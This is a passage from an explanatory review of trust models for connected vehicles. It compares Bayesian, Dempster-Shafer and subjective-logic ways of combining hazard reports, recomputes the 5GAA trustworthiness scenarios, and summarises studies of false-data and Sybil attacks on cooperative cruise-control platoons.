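| Three confirm, one denies, weight 0.6 each | Yes | 0.69 | 0.85 |

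At a weight of 0.45, three confirmations lower the Bayesian probability from 0.5 to 0.35, and a denial raises it again. This happens because the model treats each report as 55 percent likely to be wrong, so the report counts as evidence for the opposite. That makes sense for a known liar but not for an unfamiliar car that hasn't earned much trust. The error comes from using a trust level as a probability. A Bayesian model with separate estimates of how often honest cars miss events and how often they report events that didn't happen would avoid it.

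The Bayesian and Dempster-Shafer methods also treat silence differently. A car near the accident may send its normal status messages without mentioning an accident, perhaps because a truck blocks its view. The Bayesian version by Raya and colleagues counts such a message as a denial, while the Dempster-Shafer version counts it as pure uncertainty, which leaves the belief unchanged. If three cars with a weight of 0.6 confirm the accident and seven others are silent, the Bayesian probability falls to 0.16, while the Dempster-Shafer belief stays at 0.94. Ignoring silence is right for cars that could not have seen the accident, but it discards evidence from cars that drove past the spot and found nothing. IPEK avoids this problem by having cars at the location of a known event report explicitly when the hazard is absent.

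### When the reporters are not independent

The figure of 0.83 holds only if the three cars are independent. If the chance that one report is worthless is 0.55, the chance that all three are worthless is 0.55³ only when a fault in one report makes a fault in the others no more likely. Raya and colleagues justify this assumption in a footnote, on the grounds that each vehicle operates independently and reaches its own conclusion before it sends a report.

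In a Sybil attack, one sender may be posing as all three cars. Its single report justifies a belief of only 0.45, but the rule still gives 0.83. With five pseudonyms the rule gives 0.95, as much as for a report from a police car at the scene. Raya and colleagues rely on signatures to prevent Sybil attacks, but their model gives each vehicle a single key pair. Real cars hold several valid pseudonym certificates at a time.

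Even honest cars may not give independent reports. Two of them may be repeating what they heard from a third, or all three may have the same software flaw.

The theory's literature has long discussed this weakness. *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (2013) defends the rule but reports a common criticism, that it can be hard to know when pieces of evidence are independent or even what independence means. Shafer, one of the theory's founders, concedes in *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* (2010) that it is easy to construct examples in which the necessary judgements are clearly wrong. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) rejects the rule outright. In its example, two sources agree on how biased a coin is, but combining their evidence with the rule gives a much larger bias than either source indicated. It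 also argues that evidence about the same phenomenon is always dependent, because all of it depends on what is true.

The coin example is a weaker objection for accident reports. Two witnesses whose errors are independent make an accident more credible than one does, even if neither is very reliable, because both would have to be wrong for different reasons. A cautious receiver would therefore combine reports only when it has evidence that they come from different vehicles with different views of the event. Until then, it would use the largest single weight, which is 0.45 in the example.

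### What the simulations found

Raya and colleagues tested the rules with 10 or 100 reporters and average trust levels of 0.1 or 0.6. Weighted voting and Dempster-Shafer theory behaved similarly, though only Dempster-Shafer gave graded answers. With few reporters, it produced high values only when trust was high. Raya and colleagues compare this to normal human caution. Bayesian inference showed the reversal described above when trust was low.

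Raya and colleagues then added attackers who all reported the opposite of what honest vehicles reported. The more trust the attackers had, the fewer of them it took to mislead the receiver. With an average trust of 0.8 for attackers and 0.6 for honest vehicles, weighted voting withstood the most attackers and Bayesian inference the fewest. With an average of 0.3 for attackers and 0.8 for honest vehicles, Bayesian inference never favoured the attackers, because their reports counted as evidence for the opposite. Dempster-Shafer theory did not perform best in either test, but Raya and colleagues conclude that it performs best overall. Its advantages are its graded answers and its treatment of silence.

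To measure how quickly the rules reached their final values, they simulated a motorway with three lanes in each direction, speeds of 90 to 150 km/h and an average of 50 metres between cars in the same lane. Each vehicle sent a message every 300 milliseconds over a radius of 300 metres. A receiver got messages from about 43 reporters on average, and all three rules reached their final values within 100 milliseconds. That figure excludes the time the reporters need to detect the event, and the simulation assumed that every vehicle has a radio. If only one car in a hundred had one, as in Europe today, the same stretch of road would have less than one reporter on average.

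### Relaying reports over several hops

Cars can relay a warning to others beyond the original sender's range. In another simulation by Raya and colleagues, a vehicle accepted and relayed a report only if its belief in the event reached 0.5. Forty percent of the messages confirmed the event and the rest did not mention it. Reports with an average trust of 0.6 spread well over several hops, while those with an average of 0.3 had almost disappeared after the first hop. The attackers in this test did not relay anything, so the result does not show that the method stops attackers who relay each other's messages.

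If each car that believes a warning relays its own version, a receiver may also count one observation several times. In Abasıkeleş-Turgut's *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions*, cars forward the original report with its time and position unchanged, and a receiver keeps only the latest report from each sender. This prevents double counting as long as every car has only one identity.

In her simulations, when cars decided early, at up to 500 metres from the event, relaying reports over two hops cut the share of hazards that drivers failed to avoid from 12.0 to 9.1 percent. Unnecessary detours rose from 9.5 to 13.4 percent because false reports also spread further. Shahariar and Phillips describe a similar weakness in an older model that judges reports by their closeness in time and place. The model works for direct neighbours, but reports from farther away can cause many false positives.

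### What newer models have changed

Recent work mostly combines the two kinds of trust. Xi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Research on Trust Mechanism of C-V2X (Cellular Vehicle-to-Everything)*, propose a framework in which a vehicle runs several trust models in parallel, merges their results and compares the total with a threshold that suits the application. They also note that records of behaviour go out of date quickly in fast traffic, that there is no common standard for judging different types of data, and that a combined model needs more computing and more messages.

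CREST, the system in *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions*, weights each report by the sender's trust score × proximity × freshness. Each vehicle has its own score, whereas Raya and colleagues assign one value to a whole class. Proximity falls steadily to zero at 250 metres from the event, and freshness falls to zero as the report nears its age limit. A report from a vehicle with a score of 0.8, sent 50 metres from the event and halfway to its age limit, has a weight of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32.

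CREST replaces Dempster's rule with Yager's rule, which counts contradictions as uncertainty instead of discarding them and rescaling the rest. For three confirmations followed by one denial, all with a weight of 0.45, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.73 and an uncertainty of 0.15, while Yager's rule gives a belief of 0.46 and an uncertainty of 0.47. Under Yager's rule, the order of the reports also matters, and the belief is 0.65 if the denial comes first. Other recent models, including those that use subjective logic, also keep uncertainty as a separate quantity.

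The larger change is that a CREST car may put off its decision. If its belief that the hazard is present and its belief that it is absent differ by less than 0.10, the car waits a second and tries again with any new reports. Abasıkeleş-Turgut compared this with the same rule without the option to wait, at attacker shares of 10 to 40 percent. Waiting reduced wrong decisions from 7.2 to 4.7 percent. When cars that were still unsure at the hazard followed their best guess, missed hazards fell from 10.6 to 9.5 percent and unnecessary detours from 9.7 to 8.0 percent. When unsure cars kept to their route instead, they missed more hazards than cars that always decided at once. The benefit therefore comes from the extra evidence. A driver choosing a route has time to wait for it, unlike the car behind the truck.

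The threshold of 0.10 is also low, because a single report with that weight is enough to reach a decision. A coalition of attackers needs a combined weight of at least 0.2 to reverse a correct decision. If the decision was close, one well-trusted vehicle near the event could supply that weight.

False positions remain a problem for CREST, as they do for the formula by Raya and colleagues. When a quarter of the vehicles were attackers who hid real hazards and claimed to be right beside them, CREST missed 12.7 percent of hazards, while an older system that ignores position missed 11.6 percent. An optional check of claimed positions against radio signal strength reduced wrong decisions under such attacks only from 8.7 to 8.2 percent. The simulations excluded Sybil attacks and assumed permanent identities, so they do not show how CREST would perform with changing pseudonyms.

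Shahariar and Phillips propose evaluating messages in the sending vehicle. In nearly all the models they reviewed, every receiver has to assess each message itself. They found only one that checks messages before they are sent, and it uses a roadside unit to settle disputes. Checking before sending lets receivers act at once, but they then depend on a check inside a vehicle that an attacker may control.

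### Mapping trust along a road

Islam and Agarwal (2026), in *Trust as a Field*, propose a map of trust along a road segment, much like a map of congestion. At each position *x* and time *t*, the value is a weighted average of the trust scores of the vehicles nearby:

*T*(*x*, *t*) = Σ *τᵢ*(*t*) *K*(*x* − *xᵢ*(*t*)) / Σ *K*(*x* − *xᵢ*(*t*)),

where *τᵢ* is the score of vehicle *i*, *xᵢ* its position, and *K* a bell-shaped function that gives nearer vehicles more influence.

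Islam and Agarwal simulated 35 vehicles on a single lane one kilometre long. In free-flowing traffic, one malicious vehicle with a low score produced a narrow zone of low trust that moved with it. In a traffic jam, the zone became wider and stayed in place, because the vehicle hardly moved. When every vehicle had full trust, congestion had no effect on the map.

In a second experiment, roadside units every 200 metres measured trust, and a neural network estimated the values in between from 1,008 measurements. Adding the vehicles' paths reduced the root-mean-square error from 0.055 to 0.039 on the scale from 0 to 1. Without the paths, the network blurred the moving zones of low trust.

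Such a map could show a road operator where to look for problems, but it is a poor guide to whether any one vehicle can be trusted. If an honest car with a score of 1 drives next to a malicious one with a score of 0, the point halfway between them gets 0.5, provided no other vehicle is near. Islam and Agarwal also assume that every vehicle's score is already known. A model of sender trust would still have to produce those scores, and it would face the same difficulties with short encounters and changing pseudonyms.

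## Calculating a level of trust while driving

Most of these models start with a score or weight that somebody has already given the sender. 5GAA's white paper describes how a car could calculate one from evidence while it drives. The result, called the actual trustworthiness level, is the trust opinion about a piece of data or its source that current evidence supports. The car compares this level with a required level that the manufacturer sets during design.

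Much of the method comes from CONNECT, a European research project that ran from September 2022 to August 2025. It had 16 partners and a budget of €5.7 million, according to the project summary *Assessing Trustworthiness of data and actors in Cooperative, connected and automated mobility*. An early version of the method, by Hermann, Trkulja and colleagues (2024), let a car component assess whether it could trust the data it received.

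### The statement to judge

The calculation starts with a statement that is either true or false, such as "Vehicle A's position data is accurate". A car evaluates each statement separately, because another vehicle may have a good GPS receiver but a faulty brake sensor.

In the emergency-braking example, car A receives messages from car B ahead and has to judge whether the sensor that measures B's position is accurate and whether its data has integrity, meaning that nobody has altered it. 5GAA treats these as two statements joined by AND, but calculates a level of trust only for the one about integrity. The Volkswagen that reported 580 km/h could have scored well on this calculation, because its data was wrong but probably unaltered.

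Engineers also have to specify a trust model, which sets out who can give an opinion about what. Car A can form an opinion about car B's sensor from its own evidence, or it can take B's opinion of the sensor and adjust it for how much A trusts B.

### Fixed and runtime evidence

Fixed evidence, such as certification to a functional safety standard or the strength of the car's cryptography, dates from before the car went on the road. A certificate for the strictest safety level justifies more confidence than compliance with basic regulations, and a long key justifies more than a short one. Fixed evidence stays the same even if somebody tampers with the car later.

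Runtime evidence describes the car's present state. It includes attestation of the software and signs that a sensor is working within the conditions it was designed for. This evidence is often a probability, whereas a certificate is either present or absent.

In the example, car A has one piece of evidence about car B as a whole, a list of measurements that shows whether B's software is unaltered. It has three more about the sensor and its data:

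- The data arrives without transmission errors.
- Network records show no disruption of the communication.
- Attestation shows that B's applications run in isolation from other software.

The software list and the attestation result have to come from B. The white paper assumes that both cars have the same sources of evidence and does not specify how they would exchange it.

### From evidence to a trust opinion

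Car A turns its evidence into an opinion with subjective logic, a mathematical theory that extends Dempster-Shafer theory. An opinion consists of belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to one. If *r* pieces of evidence support the statement and *s* contradict it, then

*b* = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *d* = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *u* = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

With no evidence, the opinion is (0, 0, 1), which *Automotive Trust Models* (Kargl, 2022) calls total uncertainty. One piece of supporting evidence changes the opinion to (0.33, 0, 0.67), and three pieces change it to (0.6, 0, 0.4). A belief of 0.9 requires 18 supporting pieces and no contradicting evidence.

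The 2 in the formula is the default value of a prior weight, *W*. *PaTAS* (2025), which applies subjective logic to neural networks, gives the general form with *W*. With a larger *W*, the car needs more evidence to reach the same belief. Three supporting pieces of evidence and none against give a belief of 0.75 if *W* is 1, but only 0.38 if *W* is 5.

An opinion also has a base rate *a*, the probability that the car would assign to the statement without any evidence. It is usually 0.5. The base rate converts an opinion into a single number, the projected probability:

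*P* = *b* + *a* × *u*.

For (0.6, 0, 0.4), the projected probability is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Two very different opinions can have the same projected probability. Both (0, 0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) give 0.5, but the car has no evidence in the first case and plenty of conflicting evidence in the second. A car that keeps all three numbers can respond to the first case by looking for more evidence.

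*Subjective logic reasoning* argues that subjective logic suits connected driving because a car often has to judge a source quickly and from only a few measurements, which may contradict one another.

The formula weights all evidence equally, so a clean transmission counts as much as a successful attestation, even though a compromised vehicle can easily send false data without transmission errors. 5GAA calls this the simplest approach and suggests weighting the evidence by its quality. It also describes two other formulas, one with a fixed uncertainty and one in which some of the evidence counts directly as uncertainty.

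### Discounting second-hand opinions

If B gives A an opinion about the sensor, A has to reduce it according to how far it trusts B. Subjective logic calls this discounting. Let *P* be the projected probability of A's opinion about B, and (*b*, *d*, *u*) the opinion that B reports. A common version of the rule gives

(*P* × *b*, *P* × *d*, 1 − *P* × (*b* + *d*)).

The belief and disbelief that A removes from B's opinion become uncertainty. If A rates B as completely untrustworthy, *P* is 0 and B's opinion has no effect. This method does not treat a liar's report as evidence for the opposite, unlike the Bayesian method that Raya and colleagues tested.

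### Fusing several opinions

Car A now has two opinions about the same sensor and has to combine them, which is called fusion. 5GAA lists several fusion operators for different situations. Cumulative fusion assumes that the opinions rest on independent evidence, so each one reduces the uncertainty. Averaging fusion is for opinions that depend on each other, where a second one should not add certainty. Weighted fusion gives more influence to the more confident source. Two other operators deal with disagreement. One draws no conclusion if the sources disagree completely, and the other keeps what they agree on and turns the rest into vague belief.

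Any opinion with some uncertainty left can be converted back into counts of supporting and contradicting pieces of evidence. Cumulative fusion adds up these counts, and the formula above turns the totals into a new opinion.

This makes subjective logic more cautious than Dempster's rule. Three accident reports with a weight of 0.45 each gave a belief of 0.83 under Dempster's rule. In subjective logic, each report is an opinion of (0.45, 0, 0.55), which corresponds to 1.64 pieces of supporting evidence. Three reports make 4.91 pieces and give a belief of 0.71. Adding one denial with a weight of 0.45 lowers the belief to 0.57, compared with 0.73 under Dempster's rule. Both methods still need independent reports.

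5GAA prefers subjective logic to Dempster-Shafer theory partly because subjective logic can handle chains of trust, in which one vehicle relies on another's opinion. 5GAA also objects that Dempster-Shafer methods can give different results depending on the order in which they combine conflicting sources. That is true of variants such as Yager's rule, but Dempster's own rule gives the same result in any order.

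### When the car recalculates

The car updates its level of trust after two kinds of event. If a source of evidence appears or disappears, or a result changes, the car recalculates the opinions that depend on it and then the overall level. If a vehicle arrives or leaves, the trust model changes, and the car has to construct a new formula before it can recalculate the level.

The default settings of CONNECT's prototype show how quickly this might happen. They are listed on the code page for *Trust Assessment Framework*, published by vs-uulm, a software account at Ulm University. The prototype requests a check of attestation evidence every second and treats a vehicle as gone if no shared-perception message has arrived for five seconds. Users can change both settings. At 120 km/h, a car travels 33 metres in one second and 167 metres in five.

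### The emergency-braking example

In the first of 5GAA's five scenarios, two of the three pieces of evidence about the sensor are positive and one is negative. The calculation has four steps:

1. Car A's own opinion of the sensor, with *r* = 2 and *s* = 1, is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4).
2. Its opinion of car B rests on one positive result, the software list, and is (0.33, 0, 0.67). The projected probability is 0.33 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.67.
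3. Car B fully believes in its own sensor and reports (1, 0, 0). After discounting, this becomes (0.67, 0, 0.33).
4. Cumulative fusion of the opinions from steps 1 and 3 gives (0.67, 0.11, 0.22).

The white paper gives (0.66, 0.11, 0.23), which differs only by rounding. Counting the evidence confirms the result. The discounted opinion in step 3 corresponds to four supporting pieces of evidence. The two positive results and the negative one bring the total to six pieces for and one against, which gives the 6/9, 1/9 and 2/9 in step 4. In scenario 2, all three results are positive, so there are seven pieces for and none against. This gives (0.78, 0, 0.22), while the white paper has (0.77, 0, 0.22).

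The other three scenarios do not follow the same rule:

| Scenario | Evidence about the sensor | Evidence about car B | Level in the white paper | Level with discounting and cumulative fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 positive, 1 negative | positive | (0.66, 0.11, 0.23) | (0.67, 0.11, 0.22) |
| 2 | 3 positive | positive | (0.77, 0, 0.22) | (0.78, 0, 0.22) |
| 3 | 1 positive, 2 negative | positive | (0.43, 0.2, 0.37) | (0.56, 0.22, 0.22) |
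| 4 | 3 negative | positive | (0.33, 0.3, 0.37) | (0.44, 0.33, 0.22) |
| 5 | 2 positive, 1 negative | negative | (0.2, 0.265, 0.535) | (0.5, 0.17, 0.33) |

The published values for scenarios 3 to 5 appear to be plain averages. In scenario 3, the belief is (0.2 + 0.66)/2 = 0.43, whereas the averaging fusion of subjective logic would give 0.45. Scenario 5 also omits the discounting step that the other scenarios use, so its second-hand opinion is simply A's opinion of B, (0, 0.33, 0.67).

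With the consistent calculation, scenarios 1 and 2 still reach the required level and 3 to 5 still don't, although scenario 5 now misses the required belief by only 0.02. Scenario 5 also shows a problem with the method. Car A's own evidence supports a belief of 0.4 in the sensor, but including car B's opinion of itself raises this to 0.5, even though the only check on B has failed.

Scenario 4 is similar. All three results about the sensor are negative, but B's own claim outweighs them because it counts as four pieces of supporting evidence, even though B is the vehicle whose data A is trying to judge.

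All these values concern only the integrity of the data. If car A in scenario 1 had no evidence about the sensor's accuracy, the usual rule for AND, again with base rates of 0.5, would give about (0.22, 0.11, 0.67) for the full statement. Belief would fall from 0.67 for integrity alone to 0.22, and the difference would become uncertainty, so a car that used the integrity belief as its trust in the reported position would be overconfident.

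### A vehicle about which nothing is known

The white paper assumes that car A already has a trust relationship with car B, but on a motorway car A often won't have one. The following illustrative calculation is not from the white paper but uses its formulas.

Without any evidence, A's opinion of B is (0, 0, 1). With a base rate of 0.5, its projected probability is 0.5. B again reports full belief in its own sensor, (1, 0, 0), and discounting turns this into

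(0.5, 0, 0.5).

If car A has no evidence about the sensor either, this is also the final result. Its projected probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Car A therefore considers the data 75 percent likely to have integrity, although its only information is a claim from an unknown vehicle.

More generally, suppose that *r* checks on vehicle B have succeeded and *s* have failed. B's word about its own sensor then counts as 2(*r* + 1)/(*s* + 1) pieces of supporting evidence:

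| What A knows about B | B's opinion after discounting | Supporting pieces |
|---|---|---|
| One check succeeded | (0.67, 0, 0.33) | 4 |
| Nothing | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 2 |
| One check failed | (0.33, 0, 0.67) | 1 |
| Ten checks failed | (0.08, 0, 0.92) | 0.18 |

Two assumptions cause this. The first is the default base rate of 0.5, the assumed probability that an unknown vehicle is trustworthy. With a base rate of 0.1, the result would be (0.1, 0, 0.9), and with 0 it would be (0, 0, 1). The second is B's full belief in its own sensor. If B reported (0.6, 0, 0.4), car A would get (0.3, 0, 0.7). The white paper justifies the full belief because B controls the sensor directly and considers it highly reliable, but a compromised vehicle would also report full belief.

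A report from an unknown vehicle can also affect the decision. With only the sensor evidence from scenario 1, car A's opinion is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), which falls short of the required level. Adding the unknown vehicle's report changes the opinion to (0.57, 0.14, 0.29), which meets it.

One remedy is to lower the base rate, but a low value is hard to justify as an estimate. Nearly all vehicles on the road are honest, so a base rate that reflected the whole fleet would be well above 0.5 and make the problem worse. A low value is better understood as a safety policy, because an attacker can choose to be the unknown vehicle. Another remedy is an older discounting rule that multiplies by A's belief in B instead of the projected probability, so that an unknown vehicle's report has no effect. In scenario 1, however, this rule would reduce the final belief from 0.67 to 0.5, just below the required 0.52,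 so the choice of rule alone could determine whether the car may use the data.

### What the tests found

*Vehicle-to-Everything Trust* (Trkulja, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) tested a software prototype in simulated cooperative adaptive cruise control, where attackers injected false data in three ways. When the prototype combined evidence from several security mechanisms, there were 86 percent fewer crashes than with a single mechanism such as misbehaviour detection, which checks whether messages are plausible.

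This is good evidence for using several sources. It is weaker evidence for using subjective logic, since the comparison varied the number of sources, and a simpler way to combine them might have prevented as many crashes. The figure is also relative, so readers can't tell from it how often cars still crashed.

The trust calculation takes belief, disbelief and uncertainty as input, so a misbehaviour detector's output must first be translated into these values. Hermann, Trkulja and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Optimization-Based Trust Quantification for Misbehavior Detection Systems*, developed such a translation and used an automatic search to find the best settings for three versions of a detector. The best version improved the F1 score by over 13 percent compared with other current detectors. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of false data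 that the detector finds. All three versions improved with better settings, so part of the gain came from the settings rather than from the use of trust opinions.

CONNECT also tried its framework in three applications. CCAM Partnership's *CONNECT*, a summary from the European partnership for automated driving, reports these results:

- At intersections, the framework filtered out untrustworthy data and withstood attacks on perception.
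- In cooperative adaptive cruise control, it made "high-speed, flexible trust evaluations with minimal performance trade-offs".
- In the detection of slow-moving traffic, the tests showed that a distributed system can count the same evidence twice unless its designers take care.

The summary gives no times or error rates for any of them. It describes all three as real-world scenarios, but Trkulja and colleagues ran their cruise control tests in simulation. *Trustworthy data is key to rolling out automated vehicles*, an article from the European Union's research information service CORDIS, mentions a real-world demonstrator only for slow-moving traffic. The arithmetic in the five scenarios is trivial for a car's computer, but collecting the evidence takes far longer, as the half-second attestation in SPARK showed.

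The warning about double counting also applies to the braking example. The software list and the attestation of isolated applications both describe software on car B. If one flaw lets an attacker falsify both, they are not independent, and cumulative fusion makes car A more certain than it should be.

More recent figures come from tests of shared perception that used trust scores other than 5GAA's. *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception* (2026) tested two filters that suppress data from partners with low trust. With no threat present, the filters reduced detection accuracy by 13 to 21 points, mainly because they removed useful data from honest vehicles. Without a filter, corrupted data from one partner reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points, because the other viewpoints outweighed it. The study covered only one kind of corruption, which was not designed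 to mislead the detector, so a targeted attack could do more damage.

The same study measured how well trust scores separate trustworthy partners from untrustworthy ones. A score based on comparison with roadside equipment ranked a randomly chosen trustworthy partner above an untrustworthy one 78.5 percent of the time. A score based on the car's own view did so 68.5 percent of the time, or 65.1 percent when the car's estimate of its own position was poor. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. A car that used such a score to exclude others would exclude many trustworthy vehicles or keep many untrustworthy ones.

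### Gaps in the method

5GAA acknowledges that there is still no systematic way to construct the trust model or to decide how finely to divide a statement. One option is a separate statement for each type of attack, tied to the security measure that should prevent it. Every statement would then need only one type of evidence, but the model could become very large.

The right value for the prior weight *W* is also an open question, and engineers can currently choose it by rule of thumb. It is unclear how to express the reliability of each piece of evidence or the error that the calculation introduces. The formulas also do not yet capture how security measures affect one another. For example, a monitor that checks a program while it runs can strengthen integrity but reduce availability. The required level comes from a risk analysis and the actual level from counts of evidence, so comparing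 them makes sense only if they measure the same thing.

The hardest practical problem may be getting the evidence to the car that needs it. Raw evidence can disclose sensitive details about the sender and takes up radio capacity. CONNECT summarises evidence before sending it, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. 5GAA suggests that cars could exchange finished opinions, along with the formula behind them. That protects privacy better, but two manufacturers may calculate the same opinion differently, and the receiver has to trust the sender's calculation. If the sender is unknown, the receiver is again relying on that vehicle's report about its own sensor.

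5GAA therefore calls for standards on the sources of evidence, the value of *W*, the discounting and fusion rules, and the templates for common applications such as emergency braking. In the United States, *Integrated V2X Information Trust Performance Model* (Fok, Migliore and Chen, 2026) proposed a one- to two-year project to find or develop a framework for managing trust between vehicles, at an estimated cost of $250,000 to $499,000. The proposal, posted in June 2026, was listed as not funded.

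## How one compromised vehicle disturbs a platoon

Received data controls a platoon follower's accelerator and brakes several times a second, so the follower can't wait for more evidence, as a car that receives a hazard warning sometimes can. If the vehicle ahead sends false data, the follower may react before it has updated its trust in that vehicle, and the vehicles behind then have to react to the follower.

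### How a follower uses received data

Ordinary adaptive cruise control (ACC) measures the gap and the relative speed with radar and adjusts the car's speed to suit. Cooperative adaptive cruise control adds the acceleration that the vehicle ahead reports by radio. In the version that Eslami and Yu (2026) use in *Resilient Control of Switched Vehicle Platoons under False Data Injection Attacks*, the follower's acceleration command is

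*u* = *k*₁(*g* − *r* − *hv*) + *k*₂(*v*ₚ − *v*) + *k*₃(*a*ₚ − *a*).

Here *g* is the gap, *v* and *a* are the follower's speed and acceleration, and *v*ₚ and *a*ₚ are those of the vehicle ahead. The first term corrects the gap, the second matches the speeds and the third matches the accelerations. The *k*s set how strongly the follower responds to each.

*Robust model predictive cooperative adaptive cruise control subject to V2V impairments* estimates that the received value of *a*ₚ may account for about 80 percent of the total control action.

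Suppose the gap and speeds are correct, *k*₃ is 0.5, and the follower receives a false report that the vehicle ahead is braking at 6 metres per second squared. The third term alone makes the follower brake at 3 metres per second squared, although its radar has detected no change. The first two terms counteract this braking as the gap grows, so the radar limits the error, but only after the car has slowed down.

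The desired gap in this formula is *r* + *hv*, where *r* is the distance at standstill, *h* is a time gap and *v* is the speed. With Eslami and Yu's values of 5 metres for *r* and 1.2 seconds for *h*, the gap is 29 metres at 72 km/h. According to *Heterogeneous CACC Coexistence* (2025), SAE International's first recommendation for cooperative cruise control, from October 2023, also uses a time gap and assumes that a driver supervises the system. Other designs keep the same distance at every speed. *Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection* (Lyons, Boldrer and Ferranti, 2024) favours this approach because the largest fuel savings come at gaps of 5 to 10 metres.

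### String stability

When the leader brakes briefly, all the followers have to slow down too. A platoon has string stability if such a disturbance shrinks, or at least does not grow, as it passes down the line. Eslami and Yu write the condition for each vehicle *i* as

‖*a*ᵢ‖ ≤ ‖*a*ᵢ₋₁‖,

where ‖*a*‖ measures how strongly a vehicle accelerated and braked over the whole period. Small differences between neighbours add up. If every vehicle reacts 0.9 times as strongly as the one ahead, the seventh follower experiences 0.48 of the leader's disturbance. If the factor is 1.1, it experiences 1.95 times the disturbance.

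Whether a platoon can meet the condition depends on how its vehicles set their gaps and which vehicles send them data. Eslami and Yu show that a follower that keeps a constant distance and uses data only from the vehicle directly ahead always amplifies some slow disturbances, however engineers set the *k*s. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) notes that constant distances can work if each vehicle also receives data from the leader or from several vehicles ahead. The vehicles can then drive very close together at any speed, but each one depends on data from more vehicles.

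Vehicles need longer gaps without radio data. *Parasitic actuation delay limits the minimum employable time headway* (2025) presents a model in which ACC needs a time gap of more than one second. The simulated platoon was string stable at 1.2 seconds but not at 0.9.

A string-stable platoon can still crash. Lyons and colleagues point out that the usual calculation leaves out the limit that brakes reach in an emergency stop. String stability also compares each vehicle only with the one ahead, so it puts no limit on how hard the first victim of a false message may brake.

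### Why the vehicles behind react too

Suppose vehicle 3 in a platoon, counting from the leader as vehicle 0, is compromised and falsely reports hard braking. Vehicle 4 accepts the report and brakes. It then accurately reports its own braking, and vehicle 5's radar confirms this, so vehicle 5 has to brake as well.

Vehicle 5 could check every message from vehicle 4 without finding an error, because the false message has by then made vehicle 4 change speed. Ignoring that change would cause a collision. Vehicle 4 is in the best position to stop the disturbance, because its radar can show that vehicle 3 is not braking.

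If followers also use the leader's data, a compromised leader can mislead all of them directly.

### The 2017 simulations

In *Analyzing Attacks on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC)*, the standard early study of these attacks, van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2017) simulated an eight-vehicle platoon whose leader's speed rose and fell regularly. Vehicle 3, the fourth in line, was compromised but had valid credentials. They compromised a follower rather than the leader because an attacker who controls the leader controls the whole platoon anyway.

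The study tested three controllers. One keeps a constant distance, set at values from 5 to 20 metres. The Ploeg controller keeps a time gap and estimates the acceleration of the vehicle ahead if messages stop arriving. The consensus controller uses data from every vehicle in the platoon and keeps larger gaps. In one test, all messages stopped arriving, as they might under radio jamming. In the others, the compromised vehicle sent a false position, speed or acceleration.

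| Controller | No messages | False position | False speed | False acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant distance | Crashes at every distance tested | No crashes | Crashes | Crashes in most cases |
| Ploeg | A few crashes, all at 50 km/h | No crashes | No crashes | Crashes in most cases |
| Consensus | A few crashes, at 50 and 80 km/h | Crashes | No crashes | No crashes |

Each controller was vulnerable to false values in the data it relied on most. For instance, false positions caused crashes only with the consensus controller, which was the only one to use received positions directly. It tolerated false accelerations, probably because it compares data from all the vehicles.

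When messages stopped, vehicles using the constant-distance controller crashed for a wide range of times at which the loss began. Each setting was run five times, and either all five runs ended in a crash or none did. The vehicles collided with a speed difference of about 1 to 4 metres per second, or 4 to 16 km/h. False positions led to collisions with speed differences of 2 to 9 metres per second. In the runs without a crash, the loss of messages still left gaps up to 32 metres off target with the constant-distance controller and up to 86 metres off with the consensus controller.

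A longer gap did not always protect the vehicles farther back. At a gap of 20 metres, vehicle 4 avoided the compromised vehicle, but vehicle 5 ran into vehicle 4.

The simulator could not reproduce chain collisions reliably, so van der Heijden and colleagues recorded only the first collision in each run. The results therefore don't show how many vehicles would crash or how severe a pile-up would be. On a motorway, even a first impact at 10 km/h could push a car into another lane or into the path of the traffic behind.

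Many of the false values were also extreme, and van der Heijden and colleagues expected plausibility checks to detect most of them fairly easily. The study shows how much damage a controller without such checks could suffer, but not the risk for a platoon that has them.

### False information about who is in the platoon

A follower must also correctly identify which vehicles belong to its platoon and in what order. *Model-based Membership Verification in Vehicular Platoons* (Asplund, 2015) describes three vehicles, A, B and D, driving in a line. A faulty vehicle C, which is not in the line, has caused D to treat the two of them as a platoon. If A brakes, the information may never reach D, because D is relying on messages from C.

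Asplund asked whether a follower can detect such an error. He used software that searches for every physical arrangement consistent with what the follower knows. If it finds only one, the follower can rely on its list of members. If it finds several, the list might be wrong. He tested six checks:

- The messages from the listed members agree with the list.
- Every listed member has sent a message.
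- The vehicle in front is the one on the list, which a camera might confirm from its number plate.
- The vehicle behind is the one on the list.
- The measured distances between correctly working vehicles match their reported positions.
- Other platoons are far enough away to be separate.

In Asplund's main example, a follower believes it is second in a platoon of three, and up to two vehicles may be faulty. The six checks reduced the number of possible arrangements from fifteen to three. The second check, that every member has sent a message, excluded more arrangements than any other, including the check that the messages agree. Recognising the neighbouring vehicles helped much less than Asplund had expected.

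When only one vehicle was faulty, the six checks together ruled out every arrangement except the correct one. Two faulty vehicles working together could still create a false list in some cases. When any number of vehicles could be faulty, the checks ruled out no arrangements, but they did reduce the combinations of honest and faulty vehicles that could produce each one.

Asplund assumed that no vehicle can pose as another, but he notes that his model can represent a Sybil attack as extra faulty vehicles. One compromised car with several valid pseudonyms could therefore count as two or more attackers, and the good result for a single attacker would no longer apply. The moving test in *Wiggle* would help here.

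The continuous identity checks that Yousseef and colleagues propose would not expose a compromised member, because its identity is genuine.

### Platoons of strangers

Early platooning projects used a small, fixed group of vehicles that could trust one another. *TriP* (Garlichs, Willecke and colleagues, 2019) considers platoons formed on the road by vehicles that have had no previous contact. In this system, each follower compares its neighbours' reports with its own sensor measurements.

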